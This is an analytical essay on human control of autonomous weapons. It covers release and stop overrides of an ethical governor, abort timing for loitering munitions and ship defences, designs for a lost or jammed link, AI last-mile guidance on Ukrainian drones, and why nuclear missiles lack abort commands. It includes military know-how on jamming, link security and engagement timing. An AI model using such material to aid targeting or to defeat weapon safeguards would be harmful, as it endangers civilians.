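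An operator who assumes that a blocked attack is as likely to be lawful as any other proposed attack will also be far too confident that it is lawful, because the attacks a weapon blocks are not a random sample. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 proposed attacks are unlawful, and that the weapon blocks 90 of these and 90 of the 900 lawful ones. An attack picked at random from all 1,000 has a one in ten chance of being unlawful, but among the 180 blocked attacks the chance is one in two.

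Suppose a fairly good operator releases 80% of the lawful attacks that the governor blocked and 20% of the unlawful ones. This allows 72 more lawful attacks and 18 more unlawful ones. The total of unlawful attacks rises from 10 to 28, still far below the 100 that would have happened without the governor. Anger or pressure would raise the 20%, and better information would lower it.

Grimal and Pollard argue that commanders will eventually have to use AI to question their orders, as part of their duty to take precautions, and will have to respect its refusals. They compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's error. But the comparison also counts against their argument, because anti-stall systems can fail. As they acknowledge in a footnote, a malfunctioning one led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet. Pilots in two crashes had tried and failed to counteract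 that system, and 346 people died.

They also want the machine to reject a lawful order if it detects human error, such as a decision driven by revenge or self-preservation. Revenge is at least a warning sign, but self-preservation also moves a soldier to call for fire during an ambush, and a machine that treated it as a flaw would abandon people when they most needed help. The proposal also assumes machines far more capable than the governor, ones that the two lawyers would regard as "prima facie" conscious.

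Arkin and colleagues also think that a robot should refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers must. In the group's online survey, which closed in October 2007, 59% of participants thought that autonomous robots should have the right to refuse orders they judge unethical. US participants and people with more firearms experience were less likely to agree. The typical participant was a young American or western European man who liked technology, so the figure is a poor guide to what soldiers or civilians in a war zone would want. It also does not settle whether two officers should be able to overrule the robot's refusal.

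Defenders of letting a human overrule a weapon's refusal to fire make a good case that this only gives commanders a power they have with ordinary weapons, since armies already own missiles and guns that fire whenever a person decides. If an autonomous munition refuses to fire, commanders can send a crewed aircraft to attack the target instead.

If a weapon refuses to fire, switching to another brings in other people, such as a pilot who may object, and takes time in which people can calm down. These obstacles can help prevent an unlawful attack, but they can also hinder a lawful and urgent one. A unit with no other weapon in range cannot switch at all.

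### Smith's argument about human authority

*Controlling Humans and Machines* (Smith, 2016) discusses machines that restrain people, whereas much of the debate treats more human control as safer. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who also works on automated driving, is concerned that a general preference for human authority could block devices that prevent people from misusing their weapons. He takes no position on whether autonomous weapons are or should be lawful.

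Human "control" can mean total command over a weapon or only the power to check it. If meaningful human control requires an informed human decision to kill, that decision can be necessary without being sufficient, so a person and a machine could each hold a veto. This is the case when a weapon withholds fire by default and has a stop override, which lets a human halt an attack, but no release override, which would let a human make it fire after it refuses. But if people come to understand human control as total command, they will tend to see the machine's veto as a defect and a release override as the remedy.

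Smith finds the same preference elsewhere. Few cars have speed limiters or locks that keep a drunk driver from starting the engine, although these could save many lives and would rarely cause harm by failing. When states amended one of the two main road traffic treaties, they treated drivers as still in control if they could override or switch off the car's systems, including safety systems, though they exempted systems that meet international vehicle regulations. In the early Cold War, the US Strategic Air Command generally resisted technical safeguards on nuclear weapons because they might make the weapons harder to use in a war. It is also said to have set its missile launch code to eight zeros, but the Air Force denies this.

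Smith also raises the main objection to his argument, which is that soldiers could be unable to defend themselves or others if a restrictive system fails to recognise a threat. He argues that lawmakers should weigh this danger against that of human error, and that a rule assuming human judgement is best would prevent them from doing so. This is a strong reason not to include a release override in a general requirement of human control, but it does not settle whether a particular weapon should have one.

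Smith adds a complication for supporters of machine vetoes. A person may launch a weapon at a broad set of targets and rely on it to exclude the unlawful ones, which in practice can be the same as letting the weapon choose what to attack. He notes that the Harpy could count either as an automated attack or as an automated restriction on a human attack.

People who expect the machine to catch their mistakes may also be more willing to start an attack. If commanders in the earlier illustration proposed 200 unlawful attacks instead of 100, a governor that blocks 90% of them would let through 20 instead of 10. Removing the human's power to overrule a refusal would not solve this problem, because the governor fails to block these attacks.

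### Designs between free release and none

The two-person rule in Arkin's design helps most if the second person judges independently. If both people must agree and each is as accurate as the operator in the illustration, they would release 64% of the blocked lawful attacks (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% of the unlawful ones (0.2 × 0.2).

| Arrangement | Lawful attacks | Unlawful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No governor | 900 | 100 |
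| Governor without release | 810 | 10 |
| One person can release | 882 | 28 |
| Two people who judge independently | about 868 | about 14 |
| Two people, and the second always agrees | 882 | 28 |

The danger in the last row is real if the second person is the operator's immediate superior, who may have ordered the attack. In the Apache case, the pressure to kill came from outside the cockpit. An officer from another unit with a separate source of information would be a better choice.

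The procedure is also too slow for the emergency that best justifies release, when a radar is guiding a missile. A missile travelling at one kilometre per second covers 30 kilometres in half a minute. Two people could hardly read the warnings, tick off the prohibitions and send their codes in time to stop the radar from guiding it. The procedure suits an idle radar, but the munition could often attack that later anyway.

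A force could instead let one person quickly override a refusal, but only to defend people under attack. This would cover the strongest cases for an override and exclude attacks whose only benefit is to save the machine. But it can be hard to decide when people are under attack. The software could wrongly refuse again if it makes that decision, while an operator could call almost any nearby vehicle a threat. Arkin and colleagues observe that human soldiers commonly claim self-defence after killing civilians. A recording of what the operator could see would at least let investigators check the operator's claim afterwards.

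Another approach is to let people correct the evidence while the rules stay in force. The commander would report that a patrol had identified the vehicle as a fuel truck, giving the time and the name of the unit, and the governor would run its checks again. The governor's design already allows for intelligence from outside sources, so this would be a small addition. An angry commander could lie, but a specific lie with a name attached is easier to investigate than a ticked box. This seems the best option when the machine's information is wrong. It does not help if the coded rule is too strict, and it needs some protection against false reports from an enemy who has broken into the network.

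Absolute refusal can then apply to a short list of targets. The minimally just weapon's list is an obvious starting point. Galliott and Scholz also want to prevent attacks on friendly forces, and few commanders would object to losing the power to order one. For other targets, release would still be possible under one of the procedures above.

Even a short list can be stricter than the law. A hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it to launch attacks and ignores a warning to stop, but a weapon with an absolute rule would still spare it. The enemy also gains more from a false emblem if nobody can overrule the weapon. If the fuel truck beside the radar had a red cross painted on its roof, the patrol's report would make no difference, and the commander would have to find another way to destroy the radar.

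## How a human can stop a weapon after activation

A stop override raises mostly practical doubts, unlike a release override. Someone has to see that an attack is going wrong, and a command has to reach the weapon in time.

### The time a stop takes

Suppose the loitering munition is already diving at the radar when an ambulance appears on its supervisor's screen. Stopping the attack takes five steps:

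1. The supervisor notices the vehicle.
2. The supervisor understands that it is an ambulance and that the explosion would reach it.
3. The supervisor decides to stop the attack.
4. The supervisor sends the command.
5. The munition receives the command and complies, for example by pulling out of the dive.

If these steps take times *t*₁ to *t*₅, the stop works only if

*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄ + *t*₅ < *T*

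where *T* is the time from the first visible sign of trouble to the point of no return. *T* can be much shorter than the whole attack. If the ambulance arrives halfway through the dive, at most half the dive is left, and the last moments before impact do not count because the munition can no longer respond.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) puts the lag between a user's decision and the weapon's response at anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. A slow link can delay both the video reaching the supervisor and the supervisor's command reaching the weapon. The time the human needs also varies. People who have only been monitoring a machine often cannot regain their grasp of the situation quickly enough in an emergency, and Boulanin and colleagues report that people supervise better when they have an active part in the task.

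### Two worked cases

In a hypothetical case, a ship's radar system misidentifies a friendly jet as a missile when the jet is 20 km away and closing at 300 metres per second. The ship's Phalanx gun is in automatic mode, in which its computer identifies threats, fires at them and assesses whether they have been destroyed. The gun opens fire at a range of about 3,600 metres, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. Bullets can't be recalled, so the crew has to stop the gun before the jet comes within that range. The jet would cover the 16,400 metres to that point in 54.7 seconds.

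In the other case, a munition dives one kilometre at 60 metres per second, which takes 16.7 seconds. The Israeli company Elbit advertises that operators of its SkyStriker munition can abort a strike up to two seconds before impact (Watts and Bode, 2023, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*). If the same limit applies here, the supervisor has 14.7 seconds to abort the strike.

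The times for each step below are assumptions for alert, trained people, and the problem is visible from the start:

| | Ship's gun: step | Time left | Diving munition: step | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until impact | | 66.7 s | | 16.7 s |
| Too late to stop | 12 s | 54.7 s | 2 s | 14.7 s |
| Notice | 5 s | 49.7 s | 3 s | 11.7 s |
| Understand | 15 s | 34.7 s | 4 s | 7.7 s |
| Decide | 10 s | 24.7 s | 3 s | 4.7 s |
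| Send | 2 s | 22.7 s | 1 s | 3.7 s |
| Receive and comply | 1 s | 21.7 s | 0.5 s | 3.2 s |

Both stops succeed, but small changes can make them fail. In automatic mode the Phalanx ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres. If the crew first attends to the jet at that point, 18.3 seconds remain before the gun fires, but the five steps take 33 seconds.

The deadline also depends on the weapon. The NATO ship-defence missile Sea Sparrow averages 350 metres per second, according to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001). To hit the jet five kilometres out, the ship has to launch when the jet is 9.3 km away, about 36 seconds after detection. Unless the crew can abort the missile in flight, their margin shrinks from 21.7 seconds to less than three.

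The munition's supervisor has even less time to spare. If the ambulance arrives five seconds into the dive, the stop comes 1.8 seconds too late. If the ambulance is there from the start but the link delays both video and commands by two seconds, the stop just misses the deadline.

Supervisors can save time by deciding beforehand what would make them stop an attack. A rule such as "break off if any unidentified vehicle is beside the target" removes most of the need to understand the situation and decide what to do, which takes seven seconds in this example. A longer dive also gives supervisors more time, but it gives the enemy more time to shoot the munition down.

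### What a stop does to the weapon

"Stop" can mean at least five different things physically:

| Kind of stop | What happens | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | The weapon does not shoot or launch | Works only before firing |
| Break off and loiter | The munition leaves its attack path and circles | Needs height, fuel and room to turn |
| Steer to empty ground | The munition comes down away from people | Needs an empty place within reach |
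| Disarm | The warhead does not explode | The munition still falls and may leave live explosive |
| Self-destruct | The munition explodes early | Fragments fall on whatever is below |

Each weapon has its own point after which a human can no longer stop it. A munition pulling out of a vertical dive follows a curve with a radius of roughly its speed squared divided by its sideways acceleration. At 60 metres per second and three times the acceleration of gravity (about 30 metres per second squared), the radius is 3,600 ÷ 30 = 120 metres. The munition falls that far in two seconds, so an abort limit like the SkyStriker's is at least physically plausible.

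With one second left, the munition can no longer pull out. It can still shift sideways by about ½ × 30 × 1² = 15 metres, which may not spare an ambulance if the warhead is large. Disarming might still work, because it requires no change of course, but a heavy object would still hit the ground at speed. The Israeli Harop munition weighs 135 kg at launch. A sensible design could therefore respond to one stop command with whichever measure is still possible, breaking off if there is enough height and disarming if there is not.

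People can be less sure before stopping an attack if they can resume it afterwards. The American company AeroVironment advertises that operators of its Switchblade 600 can abort an attack and then commit the munition to the same target or a different one. A supervisor who is unsure about a vehicle can therefore abort, look again and lose perhaps a minute. Disarming or destroying the munition uses it up, which makes people more reluctant to stop an attack when they only suspect the target is wrong.

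Even pausing the gun can be fatal for a ship under attack. If the contact at 3,600 metres is a missile, the crew has 12 seconds to lift the pause and let the gun destroy it.

### Air defences

Many air-defence systems have an automatic mode in which a human can intervene. The National Academies describe Sea Sparrow's fire control as automatic, with people there only to step in. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work writes that the American Patriot and Aegis systems can quickly return to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. Returning to human control is useful because the crew can prevent automatic attacks and still shoot at a real threat.

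A human stop is least useful for weapons that serve as the last line of defence. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), a US Navy article, describes weapons such as Phalanx as built for threats seconds from impact and for responses faster than people can manage. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at armoured vehicles, leave even less time. A rocket fired from 200 metres away at 200 metres per second arrives in one second. The crew can switch the system off in advance, for instance when their own infantry are beside the vehicle, but they have no realistic chance of stopping an individual interception.

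The practical safeguard then comes mostly before the engagement. Crews can keep the weapon off unless they expect an attack, and forces can use radar and radio to warn civilian aircraft and ships away. If the weapon fires at the wrong target, stopping it can still prevent a second wrong shot.

Boulanin and colleagues found that, as of 2020, robotic sentry guns passed control to a human once they had detected a target, and the human decided whether to fire. Such a gun does not attack if the human does nothing, whereas an automatic air-defence gun fires unless a human stops it.

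### Loitering munitions and guided weapons

Loitering munitions are the clearest examples of weapons that people can stop late in an attack. Bode and Watts (2023) studied 24 models in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* and found that makers advertise most existing ones as having a human who authorises strikes and can abort them. The Harop's operator, for example, chooses the area where it circles, can redirect it in flight, inspects the target by camera before authorising the attack, and can call the attack off and try again.

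The older Harpy, from the same Israeli company, automatically breaks off its attack and resumes circling if the enemy radar switches off. It would not break off for an ambulance beside a radar that is still transmitting. The later Harpy NG can also ditch in a chosen area if it cannot find its target. Neither feature lets a human call off an attack.

A weapon's operating mode can also determine whether anyone can stop it. The Mini Harpy can reportedly attack radars on its own, or work under an operator who, its maker says, can halt an attack at any stage. A buyer therefore needs to know whether a munition's abort function works in autonomous mode.

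Most of this evidence comes from brochures and press releases. Watts and Bode did not see the weapons tested and do not know the orders under which armies use them. The Harop and the Switchblade show that late aborts are mechanically possible, but the operator normally picks the target, so these weapons don't show how well a supervisor would catch a wrong target chosen by software.

Operators can also redirect some guided missiles and bombs after launch. They can use a satellite link to give the US Navy's Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile a new target. A crew guiding a bomb with a laser can move the laser spot to open ground, but this works only while the bomb has enough height and speed to follow the spot.

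The British Brimstone missile shows why a force may want this kind of control. An early version worked only autonomously, and commanders could not use it under the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for laser guidance that would let a human select the target.

### Weapons that nobody can call back

Many fire-and-forget weapons, such as the Javelin missile, guide themselves after launch and cannot receive commands. The operator cannot stop them after launch, so he or she has to take all precautions beforehand. This is more worrying when the weapon searches for a target by itself than when a human has chosen the target and the flight is short.

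CNAS lists several American examples. The CAPTOR mine sat on the deep ocean floor, listened for enemy submarines and released a torpedo at them. A 1980s anti-ship version of the Tomahawk flew towards a ship's estimated position and began searching if it found nothing there. The CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small munitions, called skeets, over a group of vehicles, and each selects and attacks a vehicle within seconds.

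Work uses the skeets to argue against a rule that people must always be able to deactivate a weapon. If each skeet needed someone to permit or abort its attack, one bomb would need 40 operators. He adds that under such a rule, commanders might return to less precise, unguided weapons, which would harm more civilians.

The staffing argument is convincing only for the last few seconds of the flight. If the dispenser had a data link, one person could stop all 40 skeets before it released them, but not afterward.

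Another of Work's examples weakens the general case, because it shows that a military may decide not to field a wide-searching weapon if humans have no way to intervene. LOCAAS was an American munition that could fly up to 70 miles and search about 160 square kilometres for missile launchers, four times the area in the ambulance example. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared unintended engagements, especially in longer searches over larger areas. Work writes that a data link could have addressed the problem, but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities, including jamming.

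### One supervisor, many weapons

The more weapons one person supervises, the longer a problem with any one of them can go unseen. In the dive example, the steps other than noticing take a total of 8.5 of the 14.7 seconds, which leaves 6.2 seconds to notice the ambulance. If the supervisor looks at each screen for two seconds in turn, a problem that appears just after a look goes unseen until the next round. That wait is up to six seconds with three munitions, which is just short enough, but up to eight seconds with four, so the stop can come too late.

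Several simultaneous dives are even harder to stop. A supervisor needs eight seconds per munition to understand the situation, decide and send the command, so one who handles them one at a time can stop only one dive in time. An alarm could direct the supervisor to the right screen, but software that failed to detect the ambulance when choosing the target may well fail again.

Adding people helps up to a point. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

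people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people, and ten such drones need 21. At that rate a large swarm would lose much of its appeal, since one reason to build swarms is to do more with fewer people. Dividing the work also adds a step if the person watching for civilians has to tell someone else to press the button, so it is faster to give each of them the power to stop an attack.

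A force could use fewer supervisors by limiting how many weapons attack at once. Boulanin and colleagues note that a weapon may need less supervision on its way to the target area than when it is armed and searching there. One person could therefore watch ten munitions in transit if the software let only one dive at a time. However, the force would lose the ability to overwhelm a defence with simultaneous attacks.

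A supervisor can also stop the whole group with a single command, without working out which munition is making the mistake. If the munitions share a faulty target library, one mistake is a good reason to distrust them all. Suppose fifty munitions with the same fault attack at a rate of one a minute. If the supervisor takes just over three minutes to confirm the first mistake and halt the group, four will have attacked and the command can save the other 46 targets. If all fifty attack within one minute, the command comes too late to save any.

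A group halt also ends every lawful attack in progress, which may expose troops who depend on those attacks. Supervisors who have only this option may hesitate to use it when they doubt only one target vehicle. Large groups of weapons probably need both a group halt, for faults that the weapons share, and a way to stop a single engagement, for errors specific to one scene, such as an ambulance beside a radar.

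### Matching control to weapon and setting

The time available to intervene ranges from one second to many minutes, so a single standard of control for every weapon is hard to defend. Amoroso and Tamburrini object to two such standards. The first, a Dutch approach, places human control mainly in the planning of an attack, which can work for a known bunker but does little for targets the weapon finds along the way. The second requires close human control over every attack, which would rule out defences like Phalanx, whose lawfulness few people dispute.

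They propose a set of "if-then" rules instead. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. The "then" part sets a level on their five-level scale of human control:

| Weapon and setting | Required control |
|---|---|
| No agreed exception applies | Level 1 or 2: a human chooses each target |
| The targets are military objectives that planners have already located | Level 3: a human confirms that nothing relevant has changed |
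| The targets are people or crewed vehicles in a place without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas | At least level 3: a human checks for people who are surrendering or out of the fight |
| The weapon only defends crewed sites or vehicles, for example against shells and missiles | Level 4: a human supervises and can abort |

Machine learning and swarming, like loitering, count in favour of level 1 or 2. The proposal rules out level 5, at which no human takes part after activation, but Amoroso and Tamburrini apply this label case by case. They treat a soldier who fires a salvo at a specific line of tanks as having chosen the targets, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They do not take the same view of a Brimstone missile that searches a designated area for targets, although they call it a borderline case.

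A major strength of the proposal is that its requirements depend on the setting as well as the machine. In the ambulance example, it would require a human to choose each radar, because the munition loiters and civilians may be present. The munition would then no longer be used autonomously.

However, the proposal accepts a power to abort as sufficient in the setting where people have the least time to use it. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly concede this in a footnote, where they write that some defensive functions may be too fast for humans to follow and may need special rules. They suggest displays that use colour to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile. Such displays might shorten the second step of a stop, but they cannot lengthen the time available. Phalanx is acceptable mainly because of its narrow task and the precautions around it, though the abort button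 helps modestly.

If that is right, a narrow task and a controlled setting might sometimes justify a weapon that humans cannot stop after activation. Boulanin and colleagues allow for this in some narrow circumstances if the weapon attacks only objects, but they think weapons aimed at people probably always need human supervision or direct control. CNAS considers the CAPTOR mine's risk of unintended attacks extremely low, because it ignored surface ships and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. But Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want a human to approve each attack, because submarines have people inside. Their objection is partly moral. They think a human should make any decision to kill, so better sensors or emptier seas would not resolve it.

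The levels also differ in what happens if the supervisor is distracted and time runs out. At level 3 the weapon holds because nobody has approved the attack, while at level 4 the attack goes ahead. If a munition needed approval before starting its dive, nobody would have to stop the attack within 14.7 seconds to spare an ambulance already in view. Someone would still have to stop it if an ambulance arrived during the dive.

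## What happens when the link is lost or captured

A supervisor can stop a diving munition only if the command reaches it. Hills can block the signal and jamming can mask it with radio noise, so designers have to decide in advance what the weapon does when no signal arrives. An enemy who breaks into the link may also be able to stop the weapon.

### What a working link costs

A stop override usually needs data to flow both ways, with the weapon sending video to the supervisor and the supervisor sending commands back. An enemy who detects the video transmission can learn where the weapon is, and the commands can reveal the location of the control station. Encryption hides the content of a message but not the transmission itself. Sometimes the enemy obtains the content too. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed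 that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian attack drone.

Video is also much easier to lose than a command. The physicist Sherman Frankel, in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), calculated that sending a destruct command to a missile in flight would take a 32-bit code and a data rate of 160 bits per second. Noise in a radio receiver grows in proportion to bandwidth, so a video stream of 1.6 million bits per second would need roughly 10,000 times the power to be received equally well. The video may therefore fail while the munition can still receive a stop command. A supervisor who relies on the munition's own camera then cannot know that an ambulance has arrived. If a patrol or another drone is watching the radar, a stop command is still useful, and the munition need not transmit at all.

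Lost signals are common in war, even without enemy jamming. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that hills and buildings cut drones off from their operators. It also cites Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, who said that friendly jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones. The rule for what a weapon does when it loses its signal may apply to a large share of attacks.

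### Rules for a lost signal

Suppose jamming cuts the link just as an ambulance stops beside the radar. The munition could follow any of four rules:

| Rule | Result for the ambulance | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The munition attacks unless its own checks detect the ambulance | Nobody can correct a mistake |
| Hold fire and circle | The ambulance is safe for now, and the munition can attack if the link returns | Jamming protects the radar until the fuel runs out |
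| Return | The ambulance is safe | The radar survives, and the munition may lead the enemy to its base |
| Disable itself | The ambulance is safe if the munition comes down elsewhere | An enemy can destroy munitions just by jamming them |

Designers can program a weapon's response to a lost link to change during a mission. A munition that has not yet found a target might keep searching for a minute without a link, then circle, then return. A weapon set to "continue" may also just keep flying. CSIS describes a Ukrainian guidance system, the VGI-9, with a cruise-control mode that holds a drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area. The pilot can look for a target once the link returns.

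The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and engaging targets on their own if they lost communications. They could still finish an attack on a target that an authorised operator had already selected. The rule did not cover fully autonomous weapons, whose purpose is to select targets without an operator.

Jamming alone does not trigger the 2023 directive's requirement to break off an attack or obtain operator input. But a munition that reaches its time limit without a link cannot obtain input, so it has to break off.

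### Firing until told to stop, or only with consent

The supervisor's control depends on what the weapon does when it receives no signal. In one design, the weapon attacks unless it receives a stop command. In the other, called *continuous consent*, it attacks only while it keeps receiving a signal that permits the attack.

As before, *G* means that the weapon's own checks permit fire and *S* that it has received a stop. Let *C* be true if it has received valid consent within the last *τ* seconds. The two designs are:

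- may fire = *G* and not *S*
- may fire = *G* and *C*

If the link fails before anyone sends a stop command, a weapon that fires unless told to stop can still fire. A weapon that needs continuous consent holds fire, because its consent expires after a set number of seconds. Continuous consent therefore makes human supervision another condition for firing, and combines the ability to override the weapon with a default of not firing.

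Blair (1992), an American specialist in nuclear command, described a similar choice for missiles. An active system would destroy a missile on command, while a passive one would destroy it a few seconds after launch unless the missile had already received a coded signal allowing it to continue. The passive system checks for permission only once, whereas continuous consent requires permission throughout the attack.

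A control station can send consent automatically until the supervisor presses a button to stop it. This protects against jamming but not against a supervisor who is looking elsewhere. If the supervisor has to hold down a switch to send consent, distraction may also stop the attack. But one person can hold down only a few switches, and a tired supervisor may keep pressing out of habit.

CSIS reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. If a jammer beside the radar in the earlier ambulance example cut the link completely at 300 metres, the munition, diving one kilometre at 60 metres per second, would lose contact after 11.7 seconds. The supervisor's margin would shrink from 3.2 seconds to 0.2. If the ambulance arrived even a moment after the dive began, a munition designed to continue its attack unless told to stop would hit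 the radar with the ambulance beside it.

A munition that needs continuous consent would break off when it lost the link at 300 metres, sparing the ambulance even if nobody had noticed it. It would also break off if there were no ambulance, so the radar's crew could protect themselves with a small jammer and go on guiding missiles at aircraft.

Designers can soften this by letting consent last longer. For the munition to cross a jammed zone of radius *R* at speed *v*, consent must last for a time *τ* of at least *R*/*v*, which is five seconds here. The munition could then finish the attack, and a separate stop command would still work immediately while the link lasted. The supervisor would lose only three seconds of control, because a stop command sent in the last two seconds of the dive would be too late anyway. However, a jammer with a reach of three kilometres would require consent to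 last 50 seconds, three times as long as the dive, so the munition could make the whole dive without supervision.

An example shows what a force loses by requiring consent. Suppose it plans 100 attacks, five of which would be unlawful because an ambulance is present, and jamming cuts the link in 40% of the lawful attacks and 40% of the unlawful ones. Assume, generously, that supervisors with a working link make no mistakes.

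| Design | Lawful attacks carried out | Unlawful attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Fires until told to stop | 95 | 2 |
| Fires only with consent | 57 | 0 |

Requiring consent prevents two wrongful fires and causes 38 wrongful holds, or 19 wrongful holds for each wrongful fire prevented. More jamming would raise both numbers without changing the ratio, which depends on the share of planned attacks that are unlawful. That share is higher in a busy town than on the open sea, so requiring consent is more worthwhile in the town.

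### How jamming changed drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming has pushed designers strongly towards letting the weapon continue without the link. The most common attack drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, rising to 30 to 50% for highly skilled pilots. Jammers around the target often cut the link during the final approach, when the pilot most needs it.

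The response to jamming was "last-mile" guidance. The pilot finds a target and confirms it on the screen, then the drone's software locks on to the image and steers the rest of the way. If the lock happens outside the jammer's reach, losing the signal afterwards no longer stops the attack. With the VGI-9, the pilot can still make small corrections if the link survives.

CSIS estimates that this kind of navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine. These estimates roughly agree, since independent attempts would take an average of 6.7 drones per success at a 15% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

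These estimates come from a study based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, and no controlled trial supports them. Overcoming jamming accounts for only part of the gain, since the guidance also helps unskilled pilots, compensates for video delays of two to three seconds and follows moving vehicles. A strike counts as successful if it lands within what operators call a reasonable radius, so a drone that accurately hits the wrong vehicle could count as a success.

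Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Kyiv had published no target. By November 2025, Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) reported that jamming had forced pilots to rely on onboard AI. One pilot described a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank, which he said his unit could not have hit without the AI.

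The technology then spread to longer ranges. The newsletter Trench Art dates its large-scale use on short-range FPV drones to 2025 and on fixed-wing "middle strike" drones to 2026. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's ministry says long-range drones also switch to autonomous control for the final approach and can find their way by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images. The defence publication Janes (2026) cites a source who said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet munitions against targets inside Russia in three months. Most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet has a range of over 200 kilometres, and its optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously.

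Many of these drones are not autonomous weapons under the American directive, because a pilot chooses the target before the software takes over. CSIS found that people still decided whether to engage and could override autonomous functions. But once a drone has locked on and lost its signal, nobody can call it back, as with a Javelin missile after launch. The Hornet is capable of more autonomy, but it is impossible to tell from the number of strikes how often a person confirmed the target.

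A drone that can finish an attack without its operator may need little more to choose its own targets. CSIS describes ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on the size of a bar of soap that can detect targets by itself. With autopilot software, it can carry out a preloaded mission to find and attack targets in a given zone without communications. It can identify civilian cars and minivans, among other target types, which could help a drone spare them or attack them, depending on the instructions its users load.

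Jamming can therefore increase the danger to people near a target. A jammer beside the radar might protect both the radar and the ambulance from an older FPV drone, but it protects neither from a drone that has already locked on, and it prevents the pilot from steering that drone away.

### When an enemy can send commands

An enemy who can imitate the supervisor may be able to send false commands as well as block real ones. A forged stop command can save the radar. A forged release or a new target could turn the munition on its own side or an ambulance. Restricting the link to stop commands limits the damage an intruder can do, which is another reason to leave out a release override.

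Forging a command should be much harder than jamming the link. Frankel's 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so if the receiver accepts only 100 attempts, the chance of guessing the code is about one in 43 million. An enemy must therefore steal or break a code to disable a weapon that fires until told to stop, while simple jamming can disable one that needs consent to fire. The security of the stop channel then depends mostly on people and equipment, since a spy or a captured control station may supply the right code.

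The 2023 directive requires protection against tampering and cyberattack in proportion to the possible consequences of unauthorised interference. It also requires the U.S. Department of Defense to keep monitoring whether changes in a weapon or its surroundings call for more tests of its resistance to interference. Codes can also protect a captured weapon. The VGI-9 drone needs a PIN before each mission, and an enemy who recovers it cannot use its targeting function without the PIN.

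### Why nuclear missiles have no abort command

For decades the United States has declined to fit its nuclear missiles with an abort command, although it has long had the basic technology. Test missiles carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if a missile strays. Frankel, writing at the end of the Cold War, wanted something similar on armed missiles in case of an accidental or unauthorised launch. He pointed out that in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union had each promised to make every effort to render such a weapon harmless.

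His system would detect a launch, alert a control centre and send a coded destruct signal by satellite. It would also notify the target country, so that the country could watch the missile's destruction and would not retaliate. He calculated that a 12-watt satellite transmitter would be enough.

The main objection to a recall or self-destruct command was that an enemy might learn to use it. Thomas Power, an early head of the US Strategic Air Command, warned that such a mechanism would create a "fail-disable potential" (Allen and Levin, *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, 2024). The Air Force and Navy still held this view in 1990, when Senator Sam Nunn called for a review of nuclear safeguards. Nunn replied that a country trying to build a shield in space against missiles could surely work out a secure link to its own missiles (Los Angeles Times, *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet ‘Fail-Safe Review’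 to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch*, 1990).

Frankel also found that retired submarine commanders worried the device would make their missiles more complex and less reliable. Others might argue that a president who could abort missiles in flight would be tempted to launch them as a bluff. Frankel thought this unrealistic, but the same worry applies to a commander who activates a doubtful munition because it can be stopped later.

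To address the fear of stolen codes, he proposed a second command, a "disable code", which would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism once leaders had irrevocably decided to launch. This works for nuclear missiles because he wanted the abort for unauthorised launches. It would be little use for the munition, because the commander has authorised that attack and needs the stop to correct it if an ambulance arrives.

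In 1992, an official American review considered five kinds of post-launch destruct device, including passive and active ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) finds little public information about what the review recommended on them. However, there is compelling evidence that the Pentagon adopted its recommendation to put coded locks on missile submarines to prevent unauthorized launches. Secondary sources suggest that the Pentagon finished the work in 1996 or 1997. These locks work only before launch, so an enemy cannot use them to disable a missile in flight.

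The Russian approach suggests that the radio channel was a bigger obstacle than self-destruction itself. Blair wrote in 1992 that many of Russia's combat-ready strategic missiles already had sensors and an explosive charge to destroy them automatically if they strayed off course. Such a device needs no outside command that an enemy could steal.

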